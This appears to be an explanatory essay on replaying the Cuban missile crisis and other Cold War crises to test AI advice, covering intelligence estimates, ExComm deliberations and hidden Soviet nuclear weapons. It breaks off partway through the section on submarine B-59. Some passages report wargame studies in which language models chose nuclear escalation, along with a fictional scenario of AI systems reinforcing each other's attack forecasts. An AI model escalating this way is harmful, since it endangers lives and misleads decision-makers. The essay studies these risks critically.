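# Replaying the Cuban missile crisis and other past crises as tests of AI advice

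## What it means to replay a crisis with an AI adviser

A replay puts an adviser, real or imagined, into a past crisis to find out what it would have recommended. Replays with an artificial intelligence (AI) adviser usually use one of a few Cold War crises in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to using nuclear weapons, or one of them thought the other was about to. Some replays are written arguments, and others are computer programs built for the purpose. In recent years researchers have also used language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text.

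In its simplest form, replaying the crisis means asking what an AI would have told President John F. Kennedy to do, given what he knew on 16 October 1962. At 8:45 that morning his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. About three hours later Kennedy met the group of advisers now known as ExComm, whose discussion the AI would have joined. In the transcript at the JFK Library, Secretary of State Dean Rusk lays out two broad courses: a sudden air strike on the bases, or a slower build-up of diplomatic and military pressure that would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down. Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, was unimpressed, and wrote in *Memorandum for the record by General Carter, October 17* that Rusk "appeared to have been boxing the compass". General Maxwell Taylor's notes of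 the same meeting, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, record Kennedy as certain that the United States should at a minimum take out all the known missiles.

### The four episodes

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes at first, but he chose a naval quarantine of the island and quiet bargaining, which included an offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recent histories tend to treat the outcome more as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe than as an American victory.

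On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, one day after the CIA had reported that war was unlikely. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Berkoff, 1997), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, blames much of that error on American assumptions that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. During the fighting Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ordered a nuclear alert, DEFCON III, as a signal to the Soviet Union.

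Two episodes date from the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American intercontinental missiles were on their way. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its forces simulated preparations for a nuclear attack. According to Michael O'Hanlon's Brookings essay *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Soviet leaders worried that the exercise might be cover for a real attack and readied nuclear weapons of their own. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind.

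The mistake to avoid differs between these crises. In October 1973 officials dismissed the signs of a real attack, while in September 1983 the danger was that someone would believe in an attack that did not exist. An adviser that always counselled calm would have looked wise in the Soviet bunker and useless in Washington on 5 October 1973, so an adviser's success in one replay is weak evidence of how it would do in another.

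### What the designer has to choose

Every replay depends on four choices: when it starts, what information the adviser gets, what kind of adviser it is, and what standard is used to judge the advice. Designers do not always state these choices, and the results are hard to interpret without them.

Starting a replay even a few hours later can change the adviser's task. Around noon on 16 October, Rusk offered two broad courses of action. By the evening the White House had five before it, according to the document list in the U.S. State Department's *October 1962*. An adviser consulted at noon could have helped to shape the options, but by evening it would have had a longer list to rank.

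The information set is everything the decision-makers had in hand at a given moment, including their mistaken beliefs. It excludes hidden facts, which were true at the time but unknown to the side receiving the advice. Rebuilding the set takes care because transcripts can be incomplete or inaccurate. The JFK Library text of the noon meeting omits seven and a half pages in which analysts go through the photographs, so a language model given only that text would get the argument without most of the evidence. The full transcript, CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), runs to 35 pages for 69 minutes of conversation and warns readers to check all quotations against the tape.

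A data-driven adviser derives recommendations from recorded data and precedent, using statistics, rules or a language model, so its advice depends a good deal on which data it uses. It might use a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For example, Egypt's manoeuvres near the Suez Canal in September 1973 were the third such episode in two years, and the earlier ones had passed without war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of wargames in which experienced officials handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, argues that wars are so rare that an algorithm would tend to treat one as unlikely unless a human intervened. The study adds that this depends on the training data. O'Hanlon supposes a machine trained on the doctrine at the time of the Cuban missile crisis, under which Soviet missiles so close to American shores were intolerable,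 and he expects it to favour attack. Both claims could be right, since they assume different data.

One possible standard for judging the advice is what leaders actually did. In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had language models act out the thirteen days, then scored the run on how closely its decisions resembled those of the real leaders and on whether the crisis ended as it really had. Their program also injects a "correction event" when the run drifts from the storyline. This method suits their aim of reproducing the crisis, but it would be an odd test of advice because an adviser with a better idea than Kennedy's would score lower for it.

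Berkoff judges decisions by a standard that does not depend on their outcomes. Following the political scientist Alexander George, he holds that a good decision weighs the national interest correctly and picks the option most likely to serve it at acceptable cost and risk. He adds a checklist from the psychologist Irving Janis, which includes whether the decision-makers considered a wide range of alternatives, reconsidered the ones they had rejected, and made contingency plans. This standard is harder to apply because the judge has to set aside the known outcome. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. For example, a reader who knows that Petrov's alarm was false finds an attack with five missiles obviously implausible, but O'Hanlon thinks a different officer might have taken the five missiles for a strike on the Soviet leadership.

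An exchange from the noon meeting shows what changing one of these choices can do. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told Kennedy that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational. Nobody present could say when that would be. McNamara had noticed, according to Taylor's notes, that the site had no security guards, and he found it hard to believe that warheads were stored there. If he had seen a warhead on the site and known that the launcher could fire it, he said, "I would strongly urge against the air attack".

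Suppose an AI adviser follows McNamara's rule exactly, and the replay starts at 11:50 a.m. Given only the information available that morning, it keeps the air strike as an option, provided the aircraft go soon. If the designer adds a report of a warhead seen beside a working launcher, and changes nothing else, the adviser recommends against the strike. The second run may look better informed, but Kennedy could not have received that advice, because nobody in the room had such a report. A designer could easily make this mistake, knowing today that the Soviets did have nuclear weapons on the island.

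### Three kinds of replay

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, for example that an American air strike on 17 October would have led Soviet troops in Cuba to fire back. In an argued counterfactual, a scholar describes a machine and reasons about what it would have said. Berkoff's thesis is the most detailed case. He lists the habits of mind that distorted decisions by Kennedy and Kissinger, such as stereotypes of the opponent or haste under stress, and asks what an AI assistant would have done about them. His assistant searches records, profiles the opponent, simulates the consequences of each option and leaves the choice to the president. He concludes that when Kennedy decided the missiles must go, the simulations would have shown that he was backing Khrushchev into a corner and steered him towards a less confrontational reply.

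O'Hanlon, reasoning about the same crisis, fears that AI might have started a nuclear war. The two disagree mostly because they assume different kinds of AI. Berkoff assumes software that thinks for itself and supplies impartial probabilities, while O'Hanlon assumes a system that has absorbed the conventional wisdom of its time. Each conclusion follows fairly directly from its assumption, and without an actual machine to run, the crisis cannot show which assumption is better. Each argument also involves a second counterfactual, about whether the leader would have listened. Berkoff concedes that AI would have had negligible influence on one of Kennedy's firm convictions. Kennedy was unwilling to risk nuclear war over the obsolete American missiles in Turkey, whatever ExComm decided.

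A purpose-built computer model replaces the scholar's description with a program. The builder decides beforehand which considerations count, how they combine and which options the program can select. Robert B. Smith published a computer simulation of Kennedy's decision-making in the missile crisis in 1970, and *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), which simulates the world wars with language models, cites it as its first reference. Other people can inspect the rules of such a model and rerun it with different numbers, which they cannot do with Berkoff's imagined assistant. But the program cannot produce an option that its builder left out, and finding the options was a large part of the work in October 1962.

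With a language model, the researcher describes the situation and the role in ordinary prose instead of writing rules, and the model writes the advice. Alex de Waal did this for a very recent war in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*. He asked Claude for a memo from the national security adviser to the president on the risks of joining Israel in an attack on Iran, using only material that was public on or before 26 February 2026. Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. It gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance of rapid political collapse in Iran and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a prolonged regional war, and it warned that Iran would move early to close the Strait of Hormuz. De Waal then checked the dates of the sources and found that all were within his limit.

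His check was worth making, but it covers only the sources that the memo cites, so it cannot rule out that later knowledge shaped the forecasts. The problem is much worse for older crises, because a language model's training text is full of accounts of how they ended. Training-data leakage occurs when a model uses knowledge from after the date at which the replay is set. For example, a model playing an adviser on 16 October 1962 might suggest a trade involving the missiles in Turkey because it has read that Kennedy later offered one. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date does not remove what it has already learned, and how much this spoils the results is one of the main disputes about what replays can prove.

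### Advising and deciding

A leader can ignore an AI adviser's recommendation, but much of the best-known work on language models and nuclear war concerns systems that commit their side to an action without anyone's consent. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight "nation agents" each chose their country's actions from a fixed list over fourteen simulated days, while another language model summarised the consequences. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Computer Weekly reported the result under the headline *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*.

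Payne stresses that no government plans to hand its arsenal to a chatbot, according to Infostart's *Atomháborút kirobbantana a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). He wants to understand how these models reason because armed forces increasingly use them to support decisions. His games are only indirect evidence about that use. A model that escalates when it plays a nuclear power might still write a cautious memo when asked for advice, so its advice has to be tested directly.

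Governments have begun to make the same distinction. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed late in 2024 that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war, but their agreement doesn't rule out AI advice. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, discusses AI that would improve how early-warning information is processed, verified and presented. Such help can still be unsafe with a human in charge. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

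How much advice matters also depends on what else the leader hears and how much time there is. On the afternoon of 16 October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the United States should attack all significant military targets in Cuba, according to notes at the JFK Library. The same day Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to explore a peaceful solution before any air strike, according to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022). Kennedy had days to weigh these views, and a memo from an AI would have been one more to consider. Petrov was also an adviser, a watch officer whose recommendation would have gone to his superiors, but the missiles on his screen would have landed within perhaps twenty minutes. His superiors would have had so little time to question his recommendation that they might have done little more than accept it.

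## October 1962: what Kennedy's advisers knew and what a machine could have made of it

### A forecast from precedent

Four weeks before Kennedy saw the photographs, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet Union probably would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Their formal estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), appeared on 19 September. It is the closest thing in the record to a data-driven adviser's forecast, because it relied largely on how Soviet leaders had behaved in the past. Soviet arms shipments to Cuba were growing fast, and the analysts thought their main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They reasoned that Moscow would see that an offensive base might provoke American military intervention and so defeat that purpose. They accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a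 considerable military advantage, but judged that installing them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely, although it would also break with past practice.

Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for the estimate, defended it in a secret article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that his analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at the weapons already arriving, which suggested a strong defence, and at the history of Soviet foreign policy. Soviet leaders had moved cautiously through earlier Cold War crises, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. Kent wrote that the pattern "shouted out its negative" when they asked whether such leaders would take so large a risk there.

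Carelessness doesn't explain the mistake. A full estimate went through eight or more stages of drafting and review. Observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before 14 October, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought that at most two or three of these should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, and none of those had arrived by 19 September.

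An example with invented numbers shows why a few reports may not outweigh a strong precedent. Suppose the record of Soviet caution puts the chance of missiles at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. Three independent reports then arrive, each twice as likely to turn up if the missiles are there as if they are not. Each report doubles the odds, so they rise to 8 to 49, or a chance of about 14 per cent. A forecaster who has to name the likelier outcome would still predict no missiles, but an adviser might well recommend another spy flight, since a 14 per cent chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba is worth investigating. Kent thought the later reports justified at most softening the estimate and noting a new uncertainty, and he doubted that this would have led the government to act.

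John McCone, the director of the CIA, looked at the same arms deliveries and expected missiles. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) recounts that he told a group of senior officials so on 10 August. He kept to this view although Kent opposed it and the early photographs showed no such weapons. At the end of August a U-2 found sites for anti-aircraft missiles. McCone could see no reason for the Soviets to pay for such costly air defences except to keep American spy planes away from something, and medium-range missiles were a good candidate. He was on his honeymoon in France for most of September and argued the point by cable. The U.S. State Department's *September 1962* lists one of these cables, dated 11 September, on the board's view of Soviet motives for installing missiles.

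Kent's analysts relied on what the Soviets had done before, whereas McCone looked for a purpose that would explain what they were buying. A system that only counted past cases could hardly have reached his conclusion, because the analysts had no earlier case of such a deployment. Building an adviser on McCone's example alone would be rash, though, because he was right about only one question, and someone who habitually suspects the worst will sometimes be right. Smith quotes a scholarly study that found no interesting general lesson in McCone's dissent. Kent also objected, reasonably, that leaders given worst-case estimates either stop listening to them or take fright and choose a drastically wrong policy.

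Smith's more specific criticism is that nobody seems to have tested the estimate's assumption that Moscow understood American feeling about Castro. He suggests that if the analysts had written it down as an assumption, Washington might have told the Soviets plainly how it felt, but he isn't sure this would have changed Khrushchev's mind. A computer could have helped with this kind of check by listing what each conclusion depended on. Kent had little interest in such help. He mentioned the programmer and his computer only as an alternative to the scientific method, in a sentence that also named the medicine man.

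### What ExComm knew, and how the advice changed

The photographs of 14 October proved Kent's board wrong. They showed three sites under construction in western Cuba, and analysts in Washington matched them to known medium-range launch sites in the Soviet Union, according to The New York Review of Books. ExComm still faced harder questions about how soon the missiles could be fired, whether their warheads had arrived and what Khrushchev wanted.

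On 18 October Kennedy's advisers learned of further sites, for intermediate-range missiles that could fly about twice as far as the medium-range missiles already found. By 20 October intelligence officers thought that eight of the medium-range missiles were probably ready to fire. No photograph ever showed a nuclear warhead, so the advisers had to plan as though warheads were present, without knowing how many there were or which Soviet units held them.

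On the evening of 26 October a long private letter arrived from Khrushchev, suggesting that he would remove the weapons if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the Americans take their missiles out of Turkey. ExComm could only guess why the terms had hardened, and some members wondered whether Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him. Later that day a Soviet anti-aircraft missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had fired without Moscow's permission, but ExComm did not know this, and in Washington the shot looked like a decision by the Soviet leadership to escalate.

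The advisers changed their views in response to this information and to one another's arguments. Besides the Joint Chiefs and cabinet members, Kennedy heard from Llewellyn Thompson, ambassador in Moscow until that summer, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. The advisers considered diplomacy, a blockade, a limited air strike, a wider air campaign and an invasion.

| Date | State of the information | Advice to Kennedy |
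|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Medium-range sites in Cuba; nobody knows when they will be ready | Most of the discussion concerns air strikes, and the Joint Chiefs want broad ones. McNamara raises a blockade in the evening. Stevenson wants diplomacy first. |
| 18 October | Intermediate-range sites as well | George Ball, the under secretary of state, compares a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. Thompson prefers a blockade. Bundy fears Soviet retaliation in Berlin and argues against acting at all. |
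| 19 October | Readiness still uncertain | The Joint Chiefs press for a strike. Bundy now agrees, as do Acheson, McCone and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary. McNamara and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, argue for a blockade. |
| 20 October | Eight medium-range missiles probably ready to fire | Rusk, McNamara and Robert Kennedy support a blockade. Taylor still wants a strike. The president chooses the blockade. |
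| 27 October | A second letter, a lost U-2, and five of the six medium-range sites apparently ready | The Joint Chiefs want a strike within two days and then an invasion. Thompson wants to answer the first letter. The president is willing to consider the trade over Turkey. |

Late on 18 October Kennedy dictated a note for his own records, saying that opinion had swung during the day from a first strike towards a blockade. The shift was uneven, and Bundy went overnight from opposing any action to favouring an air strike. McCone, who had made the best forecast in the government, was on the side Kennedy rejected. Predicting what an opponent will do and choosing a response are different skills, so a machine that had matched McCone's forecast in August might still have given worse advice in October.

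The case for a quick strike depended heavily on how many missiles it would destroy. If pilots destroyed nine missiles in ten and some of the rest were ready to fire, the attack could cause the nuclear launch it was meant to prevent. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have carried out the attack, told Kennedy that even a successful strike would probably miss some of the known missiles. An adviser consulted on 16 October would have had to guess how many a strike would miss.

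### An adviser trained on doctrine

In his Brookings essay, O'Hanlon expects that a machine would have favoured attack. Before the photographs arrived, American officials already regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and a year earlier the CIA had worked with Cuban exiles in a failed attempt to overthrow Castro at the Bay of Pigs. No sensor could prove that the missiles lacked warheads. Given all this, a machine would have recommended destroying the missiles before they became operational as the cautious course. O'Hanlon thinks Kennedy resisted this logic because he had seen combat in the Second World War and had watched the bureaucracy bungle the Bay of Pigs.

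The Joint Chiefs' advice is good evidence for this argument. They had spent more of their careers working within military doctrine than any other group in Washington, and they recommended air strikes on 16, 19 and 27 October, although the facts changed a good deal between those dates. A system trained on their manuals and war plans would plausibly have agreed with them.

But O'Hanlon is writing mainly about machines with the authority to launch nuclear weapons or pre-empt an expected attack. He allows that a well-trained system might give useful advice to a human who decides. On 16 October Kennedy already leaned towards a strike, so another memo in favour of one would have added little. A machine with authority to order the strike that afternoon would have acted before anyone could reconsider. O'Hanlon sensibly concludes from this that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover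 conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons.

A memo might have had more influence on 18 or 19 October, when the advisers were divided and at least one of them was changing his mind overnight. If they had believed the machine was impartial, its support for the Joint Chiefs could have been decisive. That danger is real, but it depends on both what the system recommended and how much the people in the room trusted it.

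O'Hanlon also says that almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes. That is fairly accurate for the discussion on 16 October but wrong by 20 October, when the secretaries of state and defence and the attorney general all supported a blockade. The error matters because O'Hanlon presents Kennedy as the one man who departed from the conventional wisdom, although several advisers also did, some of them before Kennedy.

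They had also done it without learning a new doctrine. Ball's comparison with Pearl Harbor drew on something every American official knew, and the fear of a Soviet move against Berlin had been part of American planning for years. A system trained on American thinking up to 1962 would have contained these ideas along with the belief that Soviet missiles in Cuba were intolerable. O'Hanlon assumes that belief would have dominated. It might have if the designers had trained the system on war plans and exercises, as he imagines. If they had used a wider collection of diplomatic and historical writing, the same question might have produced a warning about surprise attacks.

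### An adviser that explains the other side

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same crisis in a 2024 article and in a policy brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025). Their central idea is "security dilemma sensibility". In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten another into arming. A leader with this sensibility recognises that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that his own actions may have helped to cause that fear.

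Holmes and Wheeler think AI could encourage this habit. It could sift large amounts of historical and current information and find patterns that human analysts had missed. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they value its unemotional perspective and its help in working out an opponent's several motives. They do not want it to replace anyone, because a machine cannot feel fear or trust, and leaders who relied on it too much might neglect the personal contact through which trust develops.

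On 16 October such an adviser might have reminded ExComm of the Bay of Pigs and of the American missiles in Turkey, and suggested that Khrushchev was trying to protect Cuba. That suggestion would have been mostly right. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. The military value of the missiles in Cuba appears to have been a secondary motive.

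But the September estimate had already named this fear in its first conclusion. The analysts believed the Soviets wanted to deter an American attack, yet still expected no missiles. Kent says they considered whether the Soviets would base long-range missiles in Cuba, but did not go on to argue that Moscow might see such missiles as an even stronger deterrent. They also assumed Khrushchev would see the danger as they did. Understanding an opponent's fear does not reveal what he will do about it, so Holmes and Wheeler's argument is weak as a case for better warning.

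The argument that Khrushchev's motives mattered is stronger for the bargaining that followed. Once the missiles were in place, someone who thought he wanted to dominate the hemisphere would see little point in offering him anything, while someone who thought he feared for Cuba could offer a promise not to invade, which would harm the United States much less than a war. On 27 October Thompson told Kennedy that it mattered to Khrushchev to be able to say he had saved Cuba. Thompson thought Khrushchev might still accept the terms of his first letter, and argued against trading away the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy's public reply took up the first letter's terms, while his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed.

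Thompson did much of what Holmes and Wheeler hope a machine could do, drawing on years of dealing with Soviet leaders in person. An AI would therefore have had less to add in this crisis than in one where no adviser knew the opponent. It might have helped by making his argument earlier, or by pressing it on the advisers who took the second letter and the loss of the U-2 as signs that Moscow had chosen to fight.

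Simulating the opponent is also easy to do badly. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff and recruited some former communists for it. They soon produced flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, which Kent thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. A language model that plays Khrushchev after reading many Soviet speeches could fail in much the same way, by sounding right while giving Kennedy little insight into the man who had sent the missiles.

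James Johnson, who lectures in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, answered Holmes and Wheeler in 2026. He is concerned about generative AI that produces detailed simulations of what an opponent intends and how a crisis might unfold. He argues that under acute uncertainty, leaders may see fewer options because of these simulations. If a system keeps generating vivid accounts of nuclear escalation, officials may come to treat an unlikely event as a normal part of planning. The system may also put a confident label on an ambiguous move. Each side may then prepare for the attack that its own system predicts, and the other side's system will treat those preparations as confirmation of its own prediction.

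He illustrates the last problem with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system called Starfire reports an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. American commanders raise their alert level, a Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack, and China readies its own missiles. Starfire counts that response as evidence and raises its estimate to 95 per cent, although neither government has decided to attack.

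Johnson also expects the errors to lean towards escalation, because scholars have written much more about how wars start than about crises that died down, so a model's training data will contain more about escalation than about restraint. This is plausible, and researchers can test it by asking models for advice in matched crises. Johnson wrote his own scenarios, with the help of language models, to show how the process could work, so they can't test the claim or show how often the process would occur. He grants that with suitable design and institutions AI could support restraint instead.

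Something like his fear could have arisen on 27 October. The harsher letter, the loss of a U-2 and its pilot, and the nearly finished missile sites were all consistent with a Soviet decision to escalate. A system that combined them into a single high probability of attack would have strengthened the Joint Chiefs' case for a strike. But the three events had separate causes, and the officers who shot down the U-2 had acted without orders. A system built from the same data could instead have followed Holmes and Wheeler's recommendation by offering several explanations for the U-2's loss, including a local commander's mistake, and identifying the evidence that would distinguish them.

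### What the adviser has learned from

By this point the disagreement is mainly about training. Suppose three AI advisers receive the same information on the afternoon of 27 October: both letters, the loss of the U-2 and the latest report on the missile sites. One was trained on American military doctrine. Because nearly all the missiles are ready and an American aircraft has been attacked, it recommends a strike before the position gets worse, as the Joint Chiefs did.

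Another adviser has learned from the record of Soviet behaviour. Khrushchev has backed away from earlier confrontations, so it predicts that he will back away from this one if the United States stands firm. That advice sounds calmer, and Khrushchev did withdraw. But the same reasoning had failed in September, when Kent's board judged the missiles unlikely because of the record of Soviet caution. The adviser would need a reason to trust the pattern again only weeks after Khrushchev had broken it. If it treated the deployment as proof that he had become reckless, it might reach the opposite conclusion from a single case.

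The third adviser has learned from diplomats' reports and Khrushchev's letters how Soviet leaders saw their own position. It recognizes that Khrushchev's first letter contains a request the United States can easily grant, and it recommends a reply that lets him claim to have protected Cuba. Thompson gave the same advice. This is the most attractive of the three recommendations, partly because it resembles what worked, and hindsight bias makes it look like the obvious choice. But on 27 October the evidence was also consistent with a Soviet leadership that had hardened its terms and meant to fight over them.

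Good material for this last adviser would have been the hardest to find. American manuals and plans were plentiful, but reliable evidence on Khrushchev's thinking was thin, and much of it was in the heads of a few people like Thompson. More than fifty years later, historians with far better sources still disagree about his motives. A biography of Thompson by his daughters claimed that Khrushchev saw in the missiles an irresistible chance to solve all his problems. A reviewer questioned that claim, and Zelikow (2018), in *Commentary on "'Documentary Evidence' and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives"*, disputed the reviewer's objection. A machine that gave Kennedy one confident explanation in 1962 would therefore have overstated what anyone knew.

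The published record can also mislead an adviser. Soon after the crisis, the journalists Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, both confidants of Kennedy, wrote that Stevenson alone had dissented from the president's aides and wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Foreign Policy calls their account a myth that suited the White House, because Kennedy himself had secretly adopted the trade over Turkey. A system trained on newspapers from the following years would have learned that Kennedy prevailed by refusing to bargain. In the next crisis it could have cited 1962 as a precedent for standing firm, and an official who did not know about the secret trade would have had no reason to correct it.

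Even good advice would have needed a president willing to use it. The United States Institute of Peace argues that the outcome could have been very different under another president. Johnson argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that a flexible leader who thinks in probabilities and one who holds firmly to a doctrine will respond differently to the same recommendation from a machine. Kennedy changed his mind between 16 and 20 October. A president who had settled on an air strike that first morning could have read a memo about Khrushchev's fears, agreed with it, and concluded that a frightened opponent would give way if the United States hit first.

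## What was hidden in 1962: tactical nuclear weapons and submarine B-59

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about strikes, blockades and bargains, but they all lacked the same facts. They did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use against troops on or near a battlefield. They thought there were about half as many Soviet troops on the island as there were. They also did not know that each of the Soviet submarines the US Navy was chasing carried a nuclear torpedo. An AI adviser working from American information would have missed all of this too.

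### Warheads and troops

The fullest count of the weapons comes from Soviet military documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University. Soviet ships took 98 tactical warheads to Cuba. Eighty were for the FKR, a land-based cruise missile with a range of 111 miles. Twelve were for the Luna, a short-range rocket that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the other six were bombs for Il-28 aircraft.

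The FKRs were part of the operation from the start. *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962), the Soviet defence minister's plan of 24 May, provided for 16 launchers with five nuclear warheads each. Khrushchev added the Luna warheads and the bombs in September, but turned down a proposal for 18 nuclear-armed Scud missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), McNamara later put the yield of the short-range rockets' warheads at 6 to 12 kilotons. The largest would have been slightly weaker than the Hiroshima bomb.

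The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives a total of 158 warheads because it also counts those for the longer-range missiles that Kennedy knew about. These included 36 for the medium-range missiles and 24 for the intermediate-range missiles, which never left their ship. Soviet troops did not unload some of the tactical warheads from the freighter *Aleksandrovsk* until the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October. An American landing in the middle of the month would therefore have met fewer usable warheads than one at the end, so a replay has to date its hidden facts as carefully as its information set.

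The Soviets meant to use these tactical nuclear weapons against American landing forces. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) also describes Soviet plans to use them against Guantanamo, the American naval base in Cuba.

American intelligence also badly misjudged the Soviet troops in Cuba. In February 1963 McCone announced that about 22,000 Soviet soldiers had been there during September and October. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) puts the true figure for 24 October at 41,902, citing a 1994 book by Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the operation. At least 10,000 were highly trained combat troops, but the CIA had thought the Soviets on the island were technicians and advisers.

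Most of this came out at conferences of former officials and scholars that began in the late 1980s. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* credits these conferences with much of what historians now know. At one in October 1987, Sergo Mikoyan, whose father had been Khrushchev's deputy, put the number of troops at 42,000. At another, in Havana in January 1992, Gribkov revealed the tactical warheads, which shocked McNamara, who was in the audience.

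### Who could have used the warheads

Scholars agree that only Moscow could order the use of the longer-range missiles, but they disagree about whether the same was true of the tactical weapons. On 8 September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it. Gribkov said in Havana that commanders had received the same instruction orally before they left for Cuba, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the decision would have been Pliyev's alone.

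Kramer (1995) presents the strongest challenge to this in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, arguing that Pliyev had no such authority at any point in the crisis. On 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the blockade, Malinovsky cabled Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without using the nuclear warheads. According to Kramer, that cable and another on 25 October categorically prohibited any use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval.

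On 26 October Pliyev apparently told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to authorize him to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both requests, and on 27 October it again forbade him to use tactical nuclear weapons without an order.

The National Security Archive's editors take the cable of 27 October as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow's concern suggests that commanders expected to use the weapons against a landing. Pliyev's request for authority the day before suggests the opposite, because he would not have needed to ask if he already had it. Both readings could be right if officers arrived with an oral understanding that the cable of 22 October withdrew.

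In a battle, formal authority might not have determined whether the tactical weapons were used. They had no technical locks, although Kramer points out that Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command to break the rules. The archive's editors think Soviet forces would almost certainly have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing. Gribkov's 1994 book more cautiously describes "an outside possibility" that an enterprising officer would fire one without waiting for permission. These are guesses about how frightened soldiers would have behaved, and the surviving cables cannot settle them.

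The warheads also stayed in Cuba after Americans thought the crisis was over. Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October covered only the weapons that Kennedy called offensive, and the Soviets at first planned to leave the rest and train Cubans to use them. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, came to think Castro was too unpredictable to be given them. On 22 November he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer, a law he had most likely made up. The ship carrying the last warheads left on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what was aboard.

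### B-59 on 27 October

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic coast near Murmansk on 1 October to set up a base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear, with a yield of about 15 kilotons. The rules for using the nuclear torpedo are in dispute, like those for the warheads on land. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. But on one of the submarines, B-130, the officer in charge of the weapon told his captain that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters.

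On 23 October McNamara told the US Navy to make submarines near Cuba surface and identify themselves. American ships would drop four or five practice depth charges, each about the size of a hand grenade, as a signal to come up. Washington sent a description of the procedure to Moscow, but the submarine commanders said in later interviews that it never reached them. Peter Huchthausen, who served on one of the American destroyers, wrote in *October Fury* that the commanders did receive it. Heitchue gives both versions and notes that the commanders were under strict orders to stay hidden, so it would not be surprising if they denied ignoring an instruction to surface.

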